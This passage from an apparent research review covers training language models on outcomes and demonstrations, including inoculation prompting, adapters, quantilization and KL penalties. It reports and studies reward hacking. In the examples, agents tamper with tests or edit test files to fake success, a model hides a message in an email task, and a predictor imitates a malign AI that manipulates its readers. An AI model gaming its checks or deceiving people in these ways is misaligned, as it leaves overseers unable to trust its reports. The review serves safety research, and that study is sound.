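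The method can also reduce a model's reliance on a false cue. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews on data where every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. When they told the model during training that such reviews score higher, it relied on the cue less afterwards. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost by relying on the cue.

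In four of five cases, instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model tended to protect against it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This supports the explanation from surprise. The exception was the Qwen coding model, where several instructions protected against hacking even though none produced any in the original model. Those instructions may have made hacking more likely but still too rare to observe, or there may be another cause as well.

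Kutasov and colleagues used prompts in the opposite way. They generated good behaviour with a helpful instruction, then deleted the instruction before training so that the model would learn to behave that way without it. They also report that putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses made training on them more effective. This fits the same explanation, because a good response is more surprising after such an instruction.

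### When the behaviour comes back

Inoculation can be sensitive to small changes in wording. When Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent flattery in a maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. Developers also have to know about the bad behaviour in advance, since they need to describe it.

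The behaviour also remains in the model. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still gave rare misaligned answers without any special prompt. A prompt that only described the model as a writer of code could bring back broad misalignment.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that prompts could revive the behaviour by sharing keywords with the training instruction or copying its structure. Even a prompt that negated the instruction could do so. If developers trained with "You are an evil assistant", a user who later writes "You are not an evil assistant" might bring out the behaviour the developers hoped to prevent. Inoculation can still be useful. Riché and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning for a production model.

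Their alternative replaces the instruction with a temporary addition to the network, called an adapter. It has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples of the bad behaviour alone.
2. Attach it to the model without letting it change further, and train a second adapter on the data that mixes good and bad behaviour.
3. Remove the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

The first adapter already produces the bad behaviour, so training pushes the second less towards it. The method also uses no instruction that a later prompt could resemble, and its simplest version produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did.

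Adapters can also suppress behaviour that no prompt can produce. In one test, the training answers were in French and written in a cipher the model didn't know. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French but not in the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't use the cipher on request, while all three versions of the adapter method succeeded.

Across nine tests, the simplest version strongly suppressed bad behaviour but lost more of the good behaviour than inoculation prompting did. A more complex version kept more of the good behaviour, but several of the unexpected triggers returned. The differences between methods varied widely from test to test, so it is uncertain how much better the adapters would do elsewhere.

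## Does making a model sensitive to outcomes make it safer?

Warning labels and inoculation work only on bad behaviour that developers already know about. Training on outcomes can make a harmful action less likely even if nobody has labelled it as harmful. For example, a model trained to imitate doctors who prescribed an ineffective drug will prescribe it as often as they did, whereas a model trained to favour recoveries will prescribe it less.

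This protection covers only the harms that the outcome measure records. If the measure is whether symptoms clear up within a week, training may favour a drug that works quickly but damages the liver years later. An exact clone of the doctors would avoid that drug if they did, because it copies their caution whether or not the measure reflects it.

### Imitation and consequentialism

An AI that can run a company for years or invent a new science must have some way of finding the right actions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) says he thinks this ability can come from only two sources in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will bring about the future it prefers. The other is imitation of skilled people.

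Byrnes expects consequentialism to produce ruthless behaviour by default, because the search can use any means the objective doesn't penalise. For example, a penalty for lying ends up penalising only the lies that are caught. Imitation doesn't have this tendency, since most people in the data aren't ruthless. But he argues that imitation can't take a system far beyond its human data, so developers who want superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will turn to consequentialism.

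To support this, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. The models would need a rule for deciding which new ideas to keep, and he argues that only a rule based on consequences would stop errors from building up. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human data would fade.

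Commenters object that human invention is already consequentialist, and that social instincts keep it from being ruthless. A model that imitated how people learn might pick up both the consequentialism and the social instincts. Byrnes replies that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to new subjects.

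Commenters also point out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. This weakens Byrnes's claim that today's models get their abilities "almost entirely" from imitation. In his earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2*, he wrote only that they "largely" do.

Conditioning, weighting and filtering fall between Byrnes's two categories. All three methods start from what the demonstrators did and favour the parts that led to good outcomes, so their safety depends on how strongly they select and what they select for.

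### How safe is a pure imitator?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human.

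Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One, from Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires a component that decides what to think about, and that this component has a goal and might try to take over the world to get more resources for its predictions. They reply that the component's decisions have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A simple model in which those effects stop when the calculation ends explains everything that has happened so far, so the component would have no reason to adopt a more complicated model in which its decisions affect the outside world.

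The argument concerns extinction, so it doesn't rule out ordinary harms. An accurate imitator of people lies and commits fraud about as often as they do. The argument also holds only if the model imitates people, and training text increasingly includes writing by AI.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a prompt for an article on the future of AI. The model ended the article by crediting it to "an AI writer", although its fine-tuning may have encouraged this.

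Asking a predictor for better work can make it more likely to imitate an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from top human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a request for a document that is dated a year from now and contains a complete solution to AI alignment. People are unlikely to find a solution that soon, so a good predictor might predict that a malign AI wrote the document to manipulate its readers. Imitating that document could be dangerous even if the predictor were no smarter than a person.

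Hubinger and colleagues still considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from such models. They mainly advise choosing conditions that make the model predict humans instead of AIs.

### Asking for success and getting a fake

An operator can condition a model only on observations. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If the operator conditions on the camera showing the diamond, the model may predict a future in which a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. Conditioning on a high recorded score has the same weakness, because the score can be high even when the outcome is bad.

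In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs by software agents, automatic tests score each run 0, 1 or 2. Forty runs score 1, but in ten of these the agent tampered with the tests. Five runs score 2, four of them through tampering. The other 955 runs involve no tampering and fail with a score of 0.

| Method | Honest success | Faked success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 3.1% | 1.4% | 95.5% |
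| Asking for a score of 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Asking for a score of 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Keeping runs that score at least 1 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Weighting each run by its score | 64% | 36% | 0% |

All three methods for using outcomes multiply how often a behaviour occurs by a number that depends only on the score. An honest score of 1 and a faked score of 1 get the same multiplier, so none of the methods can separate them. Asking for a score of 2 leads to more tampering, because tampering is more common among the highest scores. The same may well be true on tasks where honest top scores are very difficult to achieve.

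Removing luck from the labels doesn't help, because tampering earns its score every time.

Even so, one round of selection makes the agent far more useful. Weighting by score raises honest success from 3.1% to 64%. The trouble grows if the new policy acts again and the developer repeats the weighting. Suppose each behaviour keeps earning the same score:

| Rounds of weighting | Average score | Honest success | Faked success |
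|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 1.80 | 31% | 69% |
| 10 | 1.99 | 20% | 80% |

After the first round, the average score keeps rising while honest successes become rarer, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. If honest attempts sometimes failed and tampering never did, the faked share would approach 100% over further rounds.

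### Reward hacking in trained models

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models. In its task, the model must combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that tests it, and can cheat by editing either one. The true answer is easy to check, so the researchers could measure cheating exactly.

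They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were fakes. They trained other models on the filtered solutions and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing the test.

With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, was first trained on the filtered solutions, its cheating rate rose during reinforcement learning from close to zero to 96% in its final attempts. Honest performance got worse as cheating increased. But Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after the same training.

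In another experiment, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and varied the share of fakes. When 5% were fakes, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19%. With 10% or 20% fakes, it reached roughly 50%. Dataset size can't explain the difference because it didn't change.

Outcome training also seems to increase cheating on tasks that weren't part of the training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and measured how often each model scored well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one test, an assistant that sorts email could hide a message that recommended a better assistant.

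The rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. On average, it rose by 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already imitated transcripts from models trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have copied some of their cheating.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. V3, which learned mainly from examples after pretraining, exploited flaws in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning. Other parts of their later training differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

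Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited no flaws in Thaman's main test. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. However, models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were more difficult to find. Fixing weaknesses in the test environment, such as access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88% without reducing task success.

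These studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so their rates don't describe current systems.

Models that cheat can also misbehave in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment scores rose when models began to cheat during reinforcement learning, but not in runs where models never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting kept the scores close to those of the runs without cheating.

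### Limiting how far a policy can move

Developers can limit this damage by selecting less strongly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks actions by their expected score and then picks one at random from the top share, such as the top 10% (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It measures that share by probability under a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action.

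If q is the share it keeps, then

probability under the quantilizer ≤ β(a) / q

where β(a) is the action's probability in the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore make an action at most ten times as likely. The expected cost of its side effects is also at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody has measured those costs. An action that people take once in a million decisions would happen at most once in 100,000.

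Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, implements the idea by filtering the demonstrations and imitating only the highest-scoring share. In the software example, the top 10% of runs contain all 45 apparent successes and 55 failures. A policy that imitates these runs fakes success 14% of the time, exactly ten times the original 1.4%. If we keep only the top 0.5%, the limit rises to 200 times the original rate, which guarantees nothing because it is above 100%. The actual rate is 80%.

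The guarantee weakens when selection is repeated. Keeping the top 10% three times in a row can make an action 1,000 times as likely as it was originally. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% separately at each of ten steps can make a whole sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the type of error in the score. Quantilization offers the best guarantee when the score may greatly overrate an action but can't underrate it by more than a fixed amount, and when the demonstrators do reasonably well on whatever the score leaves out. If the score can underrate actions without limit, plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee.

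He tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. On Hopper, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning by the intended measure on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on Hopper, when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

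### Close to the model but far from people

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the original, so it can be used to compare one round of conditioning with longer reinforcement learning. If a share p of complete runs has the requested outcome, an ideal conditioned policy diverges from the original by ln(1/p) nats. In the software example, this is 3.1 nats for a requested score of at least 1 and 5.3 nats for a score of 2.

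Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit and can keep moving the model away from the original as long as the score improves. Developers of language models often add a penalty for distance from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this penalty has the same form as one round of exponential weighting, with the strength of the penalty as the temperature T. When rewards are fixed, ten ideal rounds at temperature T produce the same policy as one round at T/10. Extended reinforcement learning with a strong penalty can therefore stay closer to the original than one round of conditioning on a very rare outcome.

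Reinforcement learning also generates new attempts. A form of tampering that occurs once in a million runs will probably be missing from a fixed set of 1,000 runs, but it is likely to appear in several million attempts during training. Training can then make it more common.

Both distances are measured from the model, an imitator that only approximates the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can therefore be close to the imitator but far from the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because its training data doesn't rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitator is then at zero distance from it but infinitely far from the people. An imitator's predictions are especially uncertain in new situations, and a reward-maximising policy can exploit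 that uncertainty.

They tested this by having the language model Mixtral play both the teacher and the student in a conversation. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, and limited the teacher's total distance from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of the allowance at the start to establish a pattern of silence, and continuing it used little more. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons. With 10 nats, the teacher moved partway toward silence.

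A policy at a distance of 10 nats from the original model can always do something that the model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep replying with silence. The trained policy was therefore probably further from human behaviour than from the original model.

Quantilizers have the same weakness when their base distribution comes from a learned model, since they limit costs only relative to that model.

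Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which uses several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. When the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person. If one of the models is correct, a policy that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the imitator's probabilities for large models.

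### Keeping a simulated agent's limits

Douglas and colleagues suggest that some failures of conditioned models could be useful for safety. If a model acts as though somebody less competent will make its later choices, it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. Developers could choose training data to leave a capable model mistaken about what it controls or which long plans it could carry out. This might keep it from attempting a complicated harmful plan.

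The same paper contains the main objection, that repeated training on a model's own outputs removes these limits. Developers use such training because it improves performance, so keeping this protection would mean giving up useful abilities. The limits would also make the model less reliable. The padlock model's predictions, for instance, would have misled an overseer about which locks the model had opened.

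The limits may take a long time to disappear, since the proof covers only what happens after many rounds of retraining. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, Douglas and colleagues measured how much the model's policy when asked to win differed from its policy without a request. This gap should eventually shrink to zero. When the model moved first, the gap was 4.5 before retraining, 4.0 after one round and 4.6 after two. The model still played better after retraining, so models may become more capable even while the limits persist.
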